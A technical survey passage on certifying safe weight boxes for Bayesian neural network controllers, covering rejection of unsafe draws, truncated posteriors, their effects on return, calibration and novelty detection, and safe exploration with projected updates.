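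### Larger boxes for networks outside a closed loop

Wicker and colleagues developed the method of drawing weights and certifying boxes around them for ordinary prediction tasks. For a given set of inputs, they wanted a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for all of them. For disjoint boxes with limits lᵢ and uᵢ for the i-th weight, the bound is the sum over all boxes of

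∏ᵢ [Φ((uᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((lᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)]

For posteriors with correlated weights, they suggest estimating the probability by sampling.

Their most detailed test used a BNN with 512 hidden neurons that warns pilots of possible collisions. The network receives four numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and picks one of nine warnings. Of the four properties tested, one requires the network to advise descending for all inputs in a region, and another requires it to advise climbing. The other two each rule out one of these warnings in a region. The certified posterior masses were between 0.970 and 0.9999. For the first property, interval bound propagation took 136 seconds and certified a mass of 0.974. Linear bound propagation, which passes linear functions instead of fixed limits through the network, took 723 seconds and certified 0.980.

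The network has about 7,200 weights. By the formula for boxes around draws, 10,500 boxes can reach a probability of 0.974 only if their radius is at least 4.5σ. So here too, a high probability requires wide boxes, unless the software overstated the 0.974.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio report in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that they found an error in Wicker and colleagues' code that affects the probability calculation. They corrected it before comparing the method with their own. The masses published in 2020 may therefore be wrong. Zeng and colleagues based their merging step on the same work, but it is unclear whether they inherited the error.

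Batten and colleagues enlarge each box instead of fixing its width in advance. Their first algorithm starts with a small box around a draw and widens it in equal steps until the check fails. The second also uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It extends the box further in directions that move the output away from the unsafe side or don't change it, for example when a weight leads to an inactive neuron.

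One illustration uses a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, each with a standard normal posterior. For the input 1, the network outputs ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁)), and the output is safe if it is at most 1. The weights are unsafe only when both are positive and their product exceeds 1, so about 95% of the posterior is safe. But the largest safe box with equal sides centred on the mean spans only −1 to 1 for each weight and contains 47% of the posterior. Negative weights cannot make the output unsafe, so the box can extend without limit in the negative directions, which raises its share to 71%. Reaching 95% would take many more boxes along the curved boundary between safe and unsafe weights.

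In the experiments, all three methods were allowed the same number of calls to bound propagation. Most of the networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and the last one classifies photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the average certified mass over the test images.

| Network | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 128 neurons | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
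| 1 hidden layer, 512 neurons | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 hidden layers, 50 neurons each | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 hidden layers, 512 neurons each | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 hidden layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Convolutional network (CIFAR-10) | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The rows are not comparable with each other because the networks had to tolerate different changes to the images, from up to 0.025 per pixel for those with one hidden layer to none for the convolutional network. The gain within a row from growing the boxes was largest for the networks with one hidden layer. The gradient usually added a few percentage points, but for one CIFAR-10 image it raised the mass from 36.5% to 97.8%.

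For the network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a certified mass either above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so the averages combine two very different groups. The formula for centred boxes may explain this. For the network with two layers of 50 neurons, which has about 42,000 weights, a box of radius 3.5σ has a mass of 3 in a billion, while one of 4.5σ has 0.75 and one of 5σ has 0.98. If the check fails slightly before the box is large enough, almost no mass is certified. This also explains why the mass became noticeable only after eight steps of growth and reached its maximum after at most 13.

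Batten and colleagues point out that it would take exponentially many boxes to make up for boxes that are too small. Widening a box by one standard deviation can help more than taking millions of extra draws.

These results look much better than those for controllers, given that some of the networks have hundreds of thousands of weights. But the MNIST networks taken from Wicker and colleagues have posterior standard deviations of only about 0.00001. If a neuron receives 100 white pixels of value 1, a box of radius 5σ can shift its input by at most 0.005, so every network in the box behaves almost identically. For this reason, Batten and colleagues also trained two smaller networks with standard deviations of about 0.001, where the same box allows a shift of 0.5. The one with two layers of 50 neurons had an average mass of 71.8%, and the one with two layers of 150 had 56.4%. These two networks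 better indicate what the method can do when the weights vary appreciably, although their standard deviations are still 50 to 100 times smaller than those of the controllers.

Growing boxes would also work with the safe actions of Zeng and colleagues, whose check treats the controller as an ordinary network with limits on its output. The gradient would probably help less than it does in image classification. For one image and one competing class, the output has to stay on one side of a single limit, so many weights can change safely in one direction. A controller's output has to stay between two limits in every state of the domain. Increasing an output weight raises the action wherever the corresponding neuron is active, which can break the upper limit in one state, while decreasing it can break the lower limit in another.

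### Making only some layers Bayesian

The simplest way to raise the mass is to make fewer weights random. A box with a radius of 2σ has a mass of 0.05 when all 65 of the controller's weights are random, and 0.45 when only the 17 from the second layer on are random. Fixing the first layer also removes one source of worst-case deviations, so a larger box may pass. In the experiments of Lechner and colleagues, the certified radius in standard deviations was larger for the partly Bayesian controller in all three systems, even though its standard deviation was twice as large.

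The convolutional network in the table above is partly Bayesian too. It has five convolutional layers with fixed weights, followed by three fully connected layers with random weights. Fixing the convolutional weights reduces the number of random weights and avoids the looser bounds that arise when a convolution applies the same random weight in many places.

If only the last layer is random, the set of safe weights also becomes much simpler. The action is b + w₁h₁(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x), and in each state x the hidden outputs hᵢ(x) are fixed numbers. Keeping the action within γ of the polynomial P(x) therefore imposes two linear inequalities on the weights in each state. The set of weights that satisfy them in every state is convex, so it has no gaps or separate parts. A designer could describe it with linear inequalities for a finite selection of states, plus a small allowance for the states in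 between, instead of thousands of boxes.

The cost is a less expressive model of uncertainty. If all the random weights are in the output layer and have the same standard deviation, the action in state x has a standard deviation of

σ·√(1 + h₁(x)² + … + hₙ(x)²)

With the first layer fixed, the uncertainty depends only on how strongly the hidden neurons respond, not on whether the training data contained similar states. It is lowest when all hidden neurons are inactive, even if the state is unfamiliar. Training can give the weights different standard deviations, which helps somewhat, but the hidden layer still can't represent uncertainty about which features matter. If the designer chose a BNN to detect unfamiliar states, fixing the first layer may remove much of the benefit.

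### What a low mass means

Much of the posterior can be safe even when the certified mass is low. In the two-weight example, 95% of the posterior mass is safe, but the largest centred box contains only 47%. The other 48% consists of safe weights that a centred box cannot cover.

ReLU networks always have safe weights outside the certified box. If we multiply all incoming weights and the bias of a hidden neuron by 1.1 and divide its outgoing weight by 1.1, the network computes the same function. With σ = 0.05 and weights of about 1, each of these weights moves by roughly 2σ. The new weight vector is far outside the box of radius 0.5σ that Lechner and colleagues certified for the linear system, but it gives the same controller as a weight vector inside the box.

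The search for a proof can also fail while the box is still safe. For the same linear system with all weights random, the older method stopped at 0.5σ, while Zeng and colleagues report 2.3σ for the same controller. If their result holds for the original discrete-time system, the first box's tiny mass was due to the method, not the posterior.

To find out how much of the posterior is unsafe, we also need an upper bound on the safe mass. Batten and colleagues note that a 2023 extension of the work by Wicker and colleagues computes such bounds for networks outside a closed loop. For a controller that draws its weights once per run, simulation can give a rough upper estimate, because a network that reaches an unsafe state in even one run is unsafe. Suppose the certified mass is 0.45 and 30 out of 1,000 drawn networks fail in simulation. Then about 3% of the posterior is known to be unsafe, and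 we don't know whether the remaining 52% is safe.

If the controller redraws its weights at every step, even this division is too simple, because weights that are each safe when used throughout can be unsafe when the controller switches between them.

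## What rejection does to the controller

Once a designer has a certified set W, the controller draws a weight vector from the posterior, checks whether it lies in W and draws again if it does not. This makes the controller safe, but it takes computing time and changes the distribution of the controller's actions. That change may affect how well the controller performs and how reliably it recognises unfamiliar states.

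### The cost of a draw

The controller needs 1/m draws on average to get one in W, where m is the certified mass. For the linear system with 17 random weights, m is 0.45, so the average is 2.2 draws. For the same system with all weights random, Zeng and colleagues put the mass of the older method's box at 3.6·10⁻⁴¹. At a billion draws per second, the first accepted draw would take about 10²⁴ years. Even with the larger mass that follows from the published layer sizes, it would take 40 billion years.

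A controller with a deadline must also handle occasional long waits. With m = 0.45, about one search in 1.7 million still fails after 24 draws. A controller that redraws ten times per second would see this about every two days. If the software gives up after 24 draws, it needs a fallback inside W, such as the last accepted weight vector. The safety proof covers this fallback because the proof does not depend on how the controller picks weights from W.

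For a box and independent weights, the software uses a much faster method: it redraws only the weights that fall outside their intervals, each separately until it lands inside. This gives the same distribution as rejecting whole vectors, because the posterior density is a product with one factor per weight and the condition "w lies in the box" splits into one condition per weight. The weights therefore remain independent inside the box, and each follows its own Gaussian restricted to its interval.

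At a radius of 0.5σ, a weight lands in its interval with probability 0.383, so it needs 2.6 draws on average, and all 65 weights together need about 170. Software can avoid repeated draws by drawing U uniformly between Φ(−k) and Φ(k) and setting the weight to μ + σΦ⁻¹(U), which always takes the same time. The older boxes can therefore be used despite their tiny mass.

With a union of boxes, redrawing weights separately would be unsafe, because the first weight might come from one box and the second from another, and no check covered that combination. The software has to accept or reject the vector as a whole. If the masses that Zeng and colleagues report are right, rejection adds few draws, since a mass of 0.82 requires only 1.2 draws on average. Each draw may need a comparison with up to 5,000 stored boxes.

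If the union has a very small mass, the software can pick a box first, with probability proportional to the box's mass, and then draw each weight within it. For disjoint boxes this gives exactly the right distribution. If boxes overlap, a vector that lies in c of them comes up c times too often, so the software should accept it with probability 1/c. The average number of attempts is then the sum of the boxes' masses divided by the mass of their union, which is never more than the number of boxes, however small m is.

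### The truncated posterior

The accepted weights follow the truncated posterior, whose density is

q_W(w) = q(w)/m for w in W, and 0 elsewhere

Any two accepted weight vectors keep their relative probabilities. In one sense this is the smallest change that confines the weights to W. For any distribution r on W,

KL(r ‖ q) = KL(r ‖ q_W) − ln m

and the first term on the right is zero only if r is the truncated posterior itself.

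The most visible effect is a loss of variance. Measure a weight in standard deviations from its mean, so that it has the standard normal density φ, and restrict it to the interval from −k to k. Its mean is still zero by symmetry, so its variance is

∫ z²φ(z) dz / (2Φ(k) − 1), with the integral from −k to k

Since φ′(z) = −zφ(z), integration by parts turns the integral into (2Φ(k) − 1) − 2kφ(k). The share of the variance that remains is therefore

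1 − 2kφ(k)/(2Φ(k) − 1)

| Radius | Probability of the interval | Variance left | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.5σ | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 1.5σ | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2σ | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 3σ | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If only the output layer is random, the variance of the action shrinks by the same factor in every state, because the action is a sum of independent weights, each multiplied by a fixed number. With random weights in all layers, this holds approximately for small deviations.

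At 0.5σ, the controller is close to the mean network. In the linear system with all weights random, a weight then typically deviates from its mean by only 0.014. A designer who accepts this box could use the mean network alone and lose little variety. At 2σ, the controller keeps most of its randomness.

A low certified mass does not show that the controller has lost much. With 10,000 weights and a radius of 3σ, m is about 2·10⁻¹², yet every weight keeps 97% of its variance. Nearly every draw has a few weights outside their intervals, and truncation changes only those few. Zeng and colleagues conclude from their high masses that their sets keep "most of the expressiveness of the original BNNs", and a high mass does guarantee that the distribution of weights changes little.

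A union of boxes can shift the average weight as well as change the variance, if it extends further on one side of the mean than on the other. It can also make the weights depend on each other. For example, if two boxes are placed along a diagonal, the accepted weights tend to be both large or both small, although they were independent before rejection.

Zeng and colleagues' definition of safety requires weights to change continuously, but independent accepted draws jump. Software could move the weights in a straight line from one accepted draw to the next if both lie in the same box. Halfway along, the weights are the average of two independent draws, so they have half the variance of a single draw. Averaged over the whole line, they have two thirds of it. Such a path also cannot pass between boxes that don't touch. Because the shared certificate also covers jumps, the designer can redraw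 the weights instead and avoid both problems.

### Whether rejection "re-calibrates" the controller

Lechner and colleagues write that a safe weight set lets designers "re-calibrate" the BNN by rejecting unsafe draws. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so its 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Rejection is not designed to achieve this and may make calibration better or worse.

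There is a Bayesian reading under which rejection looks more principled. If we condition the exact posterior on W, we get a density proportional to

p(D | w) · p(w) · 1[w ∈ W]

Rejecting draws outside W from an exact posterior gives the same distribution as removing those weights from the prior and then training on the same data. If the designer had fixed W before seeing the data, for example because it follows from the dynamics, this would be ordinary Bayesian inference with a safety requirement in the prior.

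However, both methods choose W after training, since they place their boxes around the posterior means or posterior draws. The corresponding prior would therefore depend on the data, so the data would be used twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it.

W also does not represent a sensible belief about which controllers are possible. Rescaling a hidden neuron's weights can move a network out of the box without changing its actions. A prior truncated to the box would then assign zero probability to the rescaled network but not to the original, even though the two cannot be distinguished from any data.

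The equivalence also requires the exact posterior, while the controllers use an approximation with independent weights. Suppose two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in an exact Gaussian posterior, and the designer rejects all draws in which the second weight is below its mean. The mean of the first weight then rises by 0.72 standard deviations under the exact posterior, because the two weights tend to vary together, but it does not change under the independent approximation. Rejection in these controllers therefore removes unsafe values of one weight without adjusting the weights that should compensate for the change.

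None of this affects the safety proof, which holds for any distribution on W. But the truncated posterior is best understood as a design decision about which controllers may run, with probabilities that describe how the software chooses among them at random.

### How much the return can change

In reinforcement learning, a controller aims for a high expected return, the sum of the rewards that it collects during a run. Suppose the controller draws its weights once per run, and let R(w) be the expected return with weights w. Write J for the average of R over the full posterior, J_W for its average over the accepted weights and J_out for its average over the rejected ones. Then

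J = m·J_W + (1 − m)·J_out

and therefore

J_W − J = (1 − m)·(J_W − J_out)

If all returns lie between a and b, the two averages on the right differ by at most b − a, so rejection changes the expected return by at most (1 − m)(b − a). With m = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 100, the change is at most 5 points.

The equation also implies that the return improves when the accepted networks do better on average than the rejected ones. This should happen if many rejected networks crash. But an accepted network can perform worse than a rejected one, as in the earlier system x(t+1) = (1.2 − w)·x(t). Its largest safe centred box runs from 0.2 to 1.2. At w = 0.2, the controller is safe but never brings the state closer to zero. At w = 1.3, which the box excludes, the controller removes 90% of the deviation in a single step, compared with 50% for the mean network.

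If the controller draws new weights at each of T steps, the bound is much weaker. All T draws of the unrestricted controller land in W with probability mᵀ. When they do, the run has the same distribution as a run of the truncated controller. The same calculation gives a maximum change of (1 − mᵀ)(b − a). For 100 steps and m = 0.95, this is 99.4% of the full range, so the bound is practically useless. Keeping the bound below 5% of the range requires m to be at least about 0.9995.

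Discounting helps a little, because it gives later rewards less weight. Let β be the discount factor per step, and let the rewards at all steps have the same range. By the step with index t, counted from zero, the controller has made t + 1 draws, so the expected reward at that step changes by at most 1 − m^(t+1) of its range. Adding up the discounted changes over an endless run gives at most a share

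(1 − m)/(1 − βm)

of the possible range of returns. For β = 0.99, this share is 84% if m = 0.95, 50% if m = 0.99 and 9% if m = 0.999.

When m is tiny, all these bounds allow almost any change, even if the actual change is small. Take the one-weight system again with w drawn afresh at every step from a Gaussian with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2. Let the cost of a run be the sum of x(t)² over all steps, starting at x = 0.6. Each step multiplies the expected value of x² by 0.25 plus the variance of w, so the expected cost is

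0.36/(0.75 − variance of w)

Without rejection, the cost is 0.507. Truncation at 2σ lowers it to 0.501 and truncation at 0.5σ to 0.482, while the mean network has a cost of 0.480. The randomness only adds to the cost in this task, so rejection helps slightly. Rejection could raise the cost in a task where trying different actions is useful.

The bounds also require the returns to be bounded. If the controller in this example draws its weight once per run, the expected cost without truncation is infinite, because weights below 0.2 make the state grow forever. Truncating to the safe box from 0.2 to 1.2 still leaves the expected cost infinite, because weights just above 0.2 shrink the state so slowly that their costs add up to infinity. A slightly smaller box would make the expected cost finite, although the larger one is just as safe.

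The published texts of the two main papers contain no returns or calibration figures, before or after rejection. The notes to Lechner and colleagues' published code describe programs for the environments and the verification, but none for measuring returns or calibration. Zeng and colleagues refer readers to an online repository for further experimental details, which may include such measurements.

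The missing experiment would be easy to run for the older controllers. Their trained weights and environments are public, so a researcher could simulate thousands of runs with and without rejection, drawing each weight separately where the box is small.

### Evidence from cold posteriors

Research on cold posteriors provides some indirect evidence, because cooling a posterior also makes it narrower. Cooling raises the density to the power 1/τ, where the temperature τ is below 1, and renormalizes it. This reduces a Gaussian's variance from σ² to τσ². Truncation at 2σ leaves the same variance as cooling to τ = 0.77, and truncation at 0.5σ leaves the same variance as cooling to τ = 0.08. Unlike a truncated Gaussian, a cooled one still has unbounded support, so cooling alone cannot provide sure safety.

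In theory, a correct Bayesian model should predict best at τ = 1. Yet Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that lower temperatures improved neural networks' classification performance. Later researchers disagreed about the reason, as *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) recounts. Wenzel and colleagues blamed unsuitable priors, and Fortuin and colleagues later found that better priors reduce the effect. Aitchison argued that the assumed likelihood is also wrong, while Izmailov and colleagues pointed to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. McLatchie and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, including a large data set, changing the temperature does not affect predictive performance.

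Van der Vaart and colleagues' own experiments are closer to control. They trained agents with Bayesian Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each action. An agent draws one network from the posterior, takes the actions it rates highest for several steps, then draws another. They tested temperatures of 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 runs per setting. At temperature 0, only networks at peaks of the posterior remain.

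Lower temperatures brought higher returns, even in the game Breakout, where the researchers had tuned the training settings at temperature 1. Temperature 0 also had an advantage over 40 repetitions of Deep Sea, a task that requires systematic exploration, although one might expect the lost uncertainty to hurt there.

The researchers then replaced the usual Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails and fits the weights of trained networks better. This raised returns at temperature 1. A prior learned from other tasks raised them further and almost closed the gap to temperature 0 in three games. The better priors made little difference at temperature 0. These results suggest that cooling helped largely because it compensated for a poor prior.

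When the researchers also learned the likelihood from data, cooling lost its advantage, and temperature 1 beat temperature 0 in every game except Asterix, where the agents learned nothing. But all agents did considerably worse than with the learned prior alone, probably because the more realistic likelihood made the training problem harder to optimise.

These results make it plausible that a truncated controller could perform better than the original, but they don't establish it. The agents in the experiments learned while they acted, so the temperature also affected which data they collected. Rejecting weights after training changes only the finished controller. Cooling also had no safety constraint, whereas the radius of a certified box depends on what the solver can prove, so any improvement in performance from that radius would be a coincidence.

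Narrowing can also help because the approximation used for these controllers treats the weights as independent. This approximation is well known for making individual weights look too certain, but *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that its predictions can still vary too much. In the paper's cases with Gaussian posteriors, a suitable temperature below 1 recovers the predictions of the exact posterior.

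A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the exact posterior both weights have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9. The independent approximation gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. For the input (1, 1), the exact output variance is 0.2, because deviations of the two weights mostly cancel. The approximation leaves out the correlation and gives 0.38. A temperature of 0.53 or truncation at about 1.45σ would correct this error. For the input (1, −1), however, the exact variance is 3.8 and the approximation again gives 0.38. The approximation is far too confident for this input, and any narrowing makes it worse.

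### How Bayesian the posterior was to begin with

Truncating the approximate posterior does less damage if that posterior never represented uncertainty faithfully. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, 2025) tested common approximations, including variational inference, on artificial regression problems and real image classification. A Bayesian model should produce the same posterior whether it is updated on all the data at once or in several batches. The approximations failed to update consistently and lost information from old data when updated on new data. They also violated the coherence between predictions that Bayesian theory requires.

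Truncation also causes a problem if the designer later continues training. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a weight vector with zero prior probability will still have zero probability after any new data. If the truncated posterior is used as the next prior, the controller can never move outside W, even when the data clearly favour a network there. The designer can avoid this by keeping the full posterior for learning and restricting to W only the draws that control the system.

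Lechner and colleagues apparently fixed the spread of their controllers' weights in advance. If so, truncation mainly removes randomness they added, rather than uncertainty learned in training.

Kobialka et al. (2025) explain in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks* why sampling methods that explore only a local region, such as the weights around one trained solution, are not inherently at a disadvantage. But they studied ordinary sampling, and a local sampler can still reach weights that a tight safety box forbids.

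### Detecting unfamiliar states

Designers who want a warning signal can run several drawn networks on the same state and measure how much their actions differ. Truncation weakens this signal. At 0.5σ, the standard deviation of the action falls to 28% of its original value if only the output layer is random. Suppose the standard deviation was 0.2 in a familiar state and 0.6 in an unfamiliar one, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. After truncation, the values are 0.06 and 0.17, so the alarm does not go off in either state.

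In this case the designer can repair the alarm by multiplying the threshold by 0.28 as well. The disagreement shrinks by the same factor in every state, so the alarm then flags the same states as before.

Random weights in the hidden layers make the repair less reliable. In a given state, a hidden neuron may be inactive under the mean weights but switch on in some draws, which makes the networks disagree. If no weight vector in the box can switch it on in that state, rejection removes all of its contribution to the disagreement there, but only part of its contribution in other states. This can change how the states rank by disagreement, and changing the threshold can't restore the original ranking.

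Zeng and colleagues' method also limits the disagreement directly. Every accepted network must stay within γ of the same polynomial throughout the domain, so the standard deviation of the action cannot exceed γ. For three of their nonlinear systems, γ is 0.1. The limit also applies in states that the training data never covered, where a warning would be most useful. If 95% of the original draws already satisfied the limit, as the reported masses imply, the original controllers rarely disagreed by much inside the domain either.

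Truncation can also distort comparisons between controllers. The design by Lee and colleagues, for example, always applies the action of the least uncertain controller. If the designer truncates one controller at 2σ and another at 0.5σ, the second will look about three times as certain even if both were equally uncertain before truncation, and the system would favour it although it was harder to certify.

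Experiments with ensembles suggest a trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different starting points. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) replaced each network with a BNN. Once the ensembles were large enough, those with ordinary networks performed better on inputs like the training data, while those with BNNs performed better on unfamiliar inputs. Truncation makes a BNN more like an ordinary network, so it might likewise improve actions in familiar states and weaken the detection of unfamiliar ones. This is only an analogy, because the experiments did not involve control or truncation.

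Even the full posterior is an imperfect detector of unfamiliar states, because some common network designs imply priors under which exact Bayesian inference does not produce more disagreement far from the data. A designer should therefore test the warning signal on unfamiliar states before blaming rejection for the signal's failures.

If the signal does work, the designer can keep it by using the posterior separately for control and monitoring. The controller acts only with weights from W, while a monitor runs networks drawn from the full posterior on the same state and measures how much their actions disagree. These actions never reach the system, so the safety proof still holds. It also holds if an alarm makes the system switch to the mean network, provided that network's weights lie in W. Running the additional networks takes more computing time.

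## Using the certified set while the controller is still learning

A reinforcement learning agent improves by trying different actions and observing the rewards, and on a real machine some of these trials can end in a crash. Rejecting draws from the finished controller comes too late to prevent these crashes. Safe exploration means improving a controller without any unsafe runs. Lechner and colleagues propose using safe weight sets for this. The controller tries only weights from a certified box, and the box moves as the controller learns. They sketch the algorithm in their supplement but report no experiments with it.

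### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with a controller that is safe but performs poorly. It then repeats five steps:

1. Find a radius ε for which the box around the current posterior means is a safe weight set.
2. Run the controller on the system and reject every draw outside the box.
3. Use these runs to compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the means, for example with deep Q-learning or a policy gradient method.
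4. Move the means against the gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate.
5. Project the new means back into the box.

The projection treats each weight separately. If ε is 0.1 and the gradient step moves a mean from 0.5 to 0.8, the projection puts it at 0.6, the edge of its interval. A mean that moves only to 0.55 stays there.

### Why the runs are safe

The runs in step 2 are safe because all their weights come from a certified box. Steps 3 to 5 only involve computation, so they don't move the system. After the projection, the new means lie in the old box, so the old invariant already proves that the new mean network is safe.

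The invariant does not cover all draws around the new means. If a mean moves to the edge of its interval, at least half of the new draws for that weight fall outside the old box. The algorithm therefore has to certify a new radius before the next runs. If no mean has moved by more than d, the box of radius ε − d around the new means lies inside the old box, so it needs no new proof.

The sketch ends with a gradient step and a projection, so the controller it returns has no certified radius. Its mean network is safe, but before the controller may draw weights at random, the designer must either run one more radius search or have the controller keep rejecting draws outside the last certified box. Rejection works because the proof holds for any distribution within that box.

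The first controller must already be certifiable, which rules out most untrained networks. In the one-weight system from earlier, a mean of 0 lets the state grow by 20% per step, so the algorithm could not start. A designer would need to start with a hand-made rule or a controller trained in simulation, and the solver would still have to find a proof for it.

Each new box also has its own invariant, so updating mid-run carries the switching risk described earlier, that the current state may lie outside the new invariant. The system therefore has to return safely to an initial state before an update takes effect. The safe actions of Zeng and colleagues would avoid this problem because all their boxes share one barrier certificate.

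The proof requires an exact model of the dynamics, so a designer could use that model to train the controller in simulation, where crashes do no harm, and certify only the final result. Safe exploration is worthwhile mainly when real runs provide information that the model lacks, such as how comfortable passengers find the ride.

### How the exploration radius changes

In the one-weight system, weights between 0.2 and 2.2 are safe. If the mean is 0.7, the largest safe radius is 0.5, so one update can move the mean anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2.

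If the update moves the mean to 1.2, the safe radius grows to 1.0, or five of the original standard deviations, so the controller would reject almost no draws. A reward for bringing the state to zero quickly favours this direction, because a weight of 1.2 does it in one step.

A reward that only penalises large actions in short runs favours the opposite direction. If the mean moves to 0.2, the mean network is still safe, but the radius is zero because any smaller weight is unsafe. The controller can no longer explore, and it cannot recover because the next projection also has a radius of zero and returns the mean to 0.2 whatever the gradient is.

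These are the two extremes for any number of weights. The largest safe radius cannot grow or shrink by more than the largest change in any one mean. If it did, the larger of the two boxes would contain a safe box centered on the other box's means and larger than the supposed maximum there.

Projecting the means into a box with half the certified radius prevents the algorithm from getting stuck, because at least half the radius then remains after each update. In the example, a learner that keeps moving toward 0.2 would go from 0.7 to 0.45 and then to 0.325, while the radius would shrink from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125. The learner slows near the boundary but can still move away from it.

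### The cost of certifying at every step

The published runtimes suggest that certifying after every gradient step would be impractical. With all weights random, certification with bootstrapping took 96 seconds for the linear system and 877 seconds for the pendulum. Training often needs thousands of gradient steps. For example, the settings that Anisimov and colleagues used to adapt agents in a small grid world allow about 8,000. With 8,000 steps, certification alone would take about 9 days for the linear system and 81 days for the pendulum.

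Starting each search from the previous invariant should save time, especially after a small update. Lechner and colleagues saw this saving when they enlarged a box around fixed means, but they did not measure it for means that move. But a search for the largest radius usually ends with a failed test, which can use up the whole time limit.

However, the learner can take many gradient steps inside one certified box, while the controller rejects all draws outside it, and certify a new box only when the means approach the edge. For the linear system with all weights random, the certified radius is 0.025. If each step changes a weight by at most 0.0003, the learner can take at least 80 steps within this radius. Certifying once per 80 steps would reduce the 9 days to less than 3 hours.

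The drawback is that exploration becomes one-sided. When a weight's mean is at the upper edge of the box, all accepted draws for that weight lie below the mean, so the controller explores only in the direction the mean came from and not in the direction the gradient points.

### What projection does to the speed of learning

Projection slows learning only when the gradient step would leave the box. The size of the slowdown depends on the path the learner takes through weight space. In the one-weight system, a learner that starts with a mean of 0.3 has a box of radius 0.1. If it moves toward 1.2, the radius doubles with each update, so the mean moves to 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 and reaches 1.2 on the fourth update. If the radius stays at 0.025, as it might in a larger network, changing a weight by 1 takes at least 40 boxes.

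Projection can also change the direction of the update. With a radius of 0.025, a step of 0.3 in one weight and 0.01 in another becomes 0.025 and 0.01, so the first weight moves 2.5 times as far as the second instead of 30 times. Each weight still moves in its original direction, so a small enough plain gradient step reduces the loss, but the learner may take a longer path.

A small radius also makes the gradient harder to estimate. Suppose the learner estimates it by comparing runs with different weights. At a radius of 0.5σ, truncation reduces the standard deviation of each weight to 28% of its original value, so the differences in return shrink by about the same factor. If random starting states add as much noise as before, the learner needs about 12 times as many runs for the same precision.

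### Certified regions for updating trained networks

More recent methods certify a region once and then keep all updates inside it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* does this for supervised learning, where a network that learns a new task can lose accuracy on an old one. It searches for a large box of weights in which every network keeps at least a given accuracy on the old task. After each training step, it moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest edge, as in the projection of Lechner and colleagues.

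Checking a box with interval bound propagation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once on the same data. This is far less than searching for an invariant requires, but the guarantee covers individual predictions and not a closed loop. The guarantee is also partly statistical, because the method measures accuracy on a finite sample. With 10,000 test examples, the measured worst-case accuracy has to exceed the required level by about 1.5 percentage points to give 99% confidence.

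Unlike the boxes of Lechner and colleagues, these boxes can have a different width for each weight. This gives the learner more room, but the largest box is not always the most useful. In one experiment, the box was still growing after 1,000 optimisation steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task had appeared early. The optimiser had mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and left the important weights almost no room to change.

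Data from the next task could partly correct this. In a test with handwritten digits, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. Using the new data to decide which weights to keep fixed, and enlarging the box only in the others, raised accuracy to 73% on average, although results varied widely between runs. A controller that explores could benefit in the same way from wide intervals for the weights that matter most to its reward.

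Depth also limits how large the boxes can be. Interval bounds loosen with every layer, so uncertainty in the early layers has the greatest effect on the final bound, and in a deep network these layers may have almost no room to change. For later tasks with the image network ResNet18, the researchers trained only the final layer. In their language model tests, they trained only a linear layer on top of the models' fixed outputs.

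### Keeping an old task safe while learning a new one

Anisimov and colleagues extend this approach to agents in grid worlds, and their certified box, described earlier, does cover a closed loop.

Searching for the box with gradients requires a smooth measure of safety, so the method uses the total probability that the network assigns to safe actions in a state. If M actions are safe and their total probability is above M/(M + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1). All unsafe actions together have less than 1/(M + 1), so the most probable action must be safe. If three of four actions are safe, the threshold is 0.75. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may leave out some safe networks.

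Here too, the starting agent must be safe. The researchers trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, then trained it further until it chose a safe action in every state on their list. Next, they computed the box and let PPO adapt the agent to a new task, moving the weights back into the box after every update. The table shows the results for Frozen Lake, where the new task has holes in different places.

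| Grid | Method of adaptation | Listed states with a safe choice, old task | Safe runs, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | No constraint | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4×4 | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4×4 | Certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8 | No constraint | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8 | Elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8 | Certified box | 100% | 100% | 88% |

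The box preserved safety in every run but slightly reduced the success rate on the larger grid. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the 88% success rate matches seven successes in eight runs, while the paper reports ten runs. The box is not guaranteed to contain a good controller for the new task. The researchers leave the size of the boxes, and how it depends on the network, to future work.

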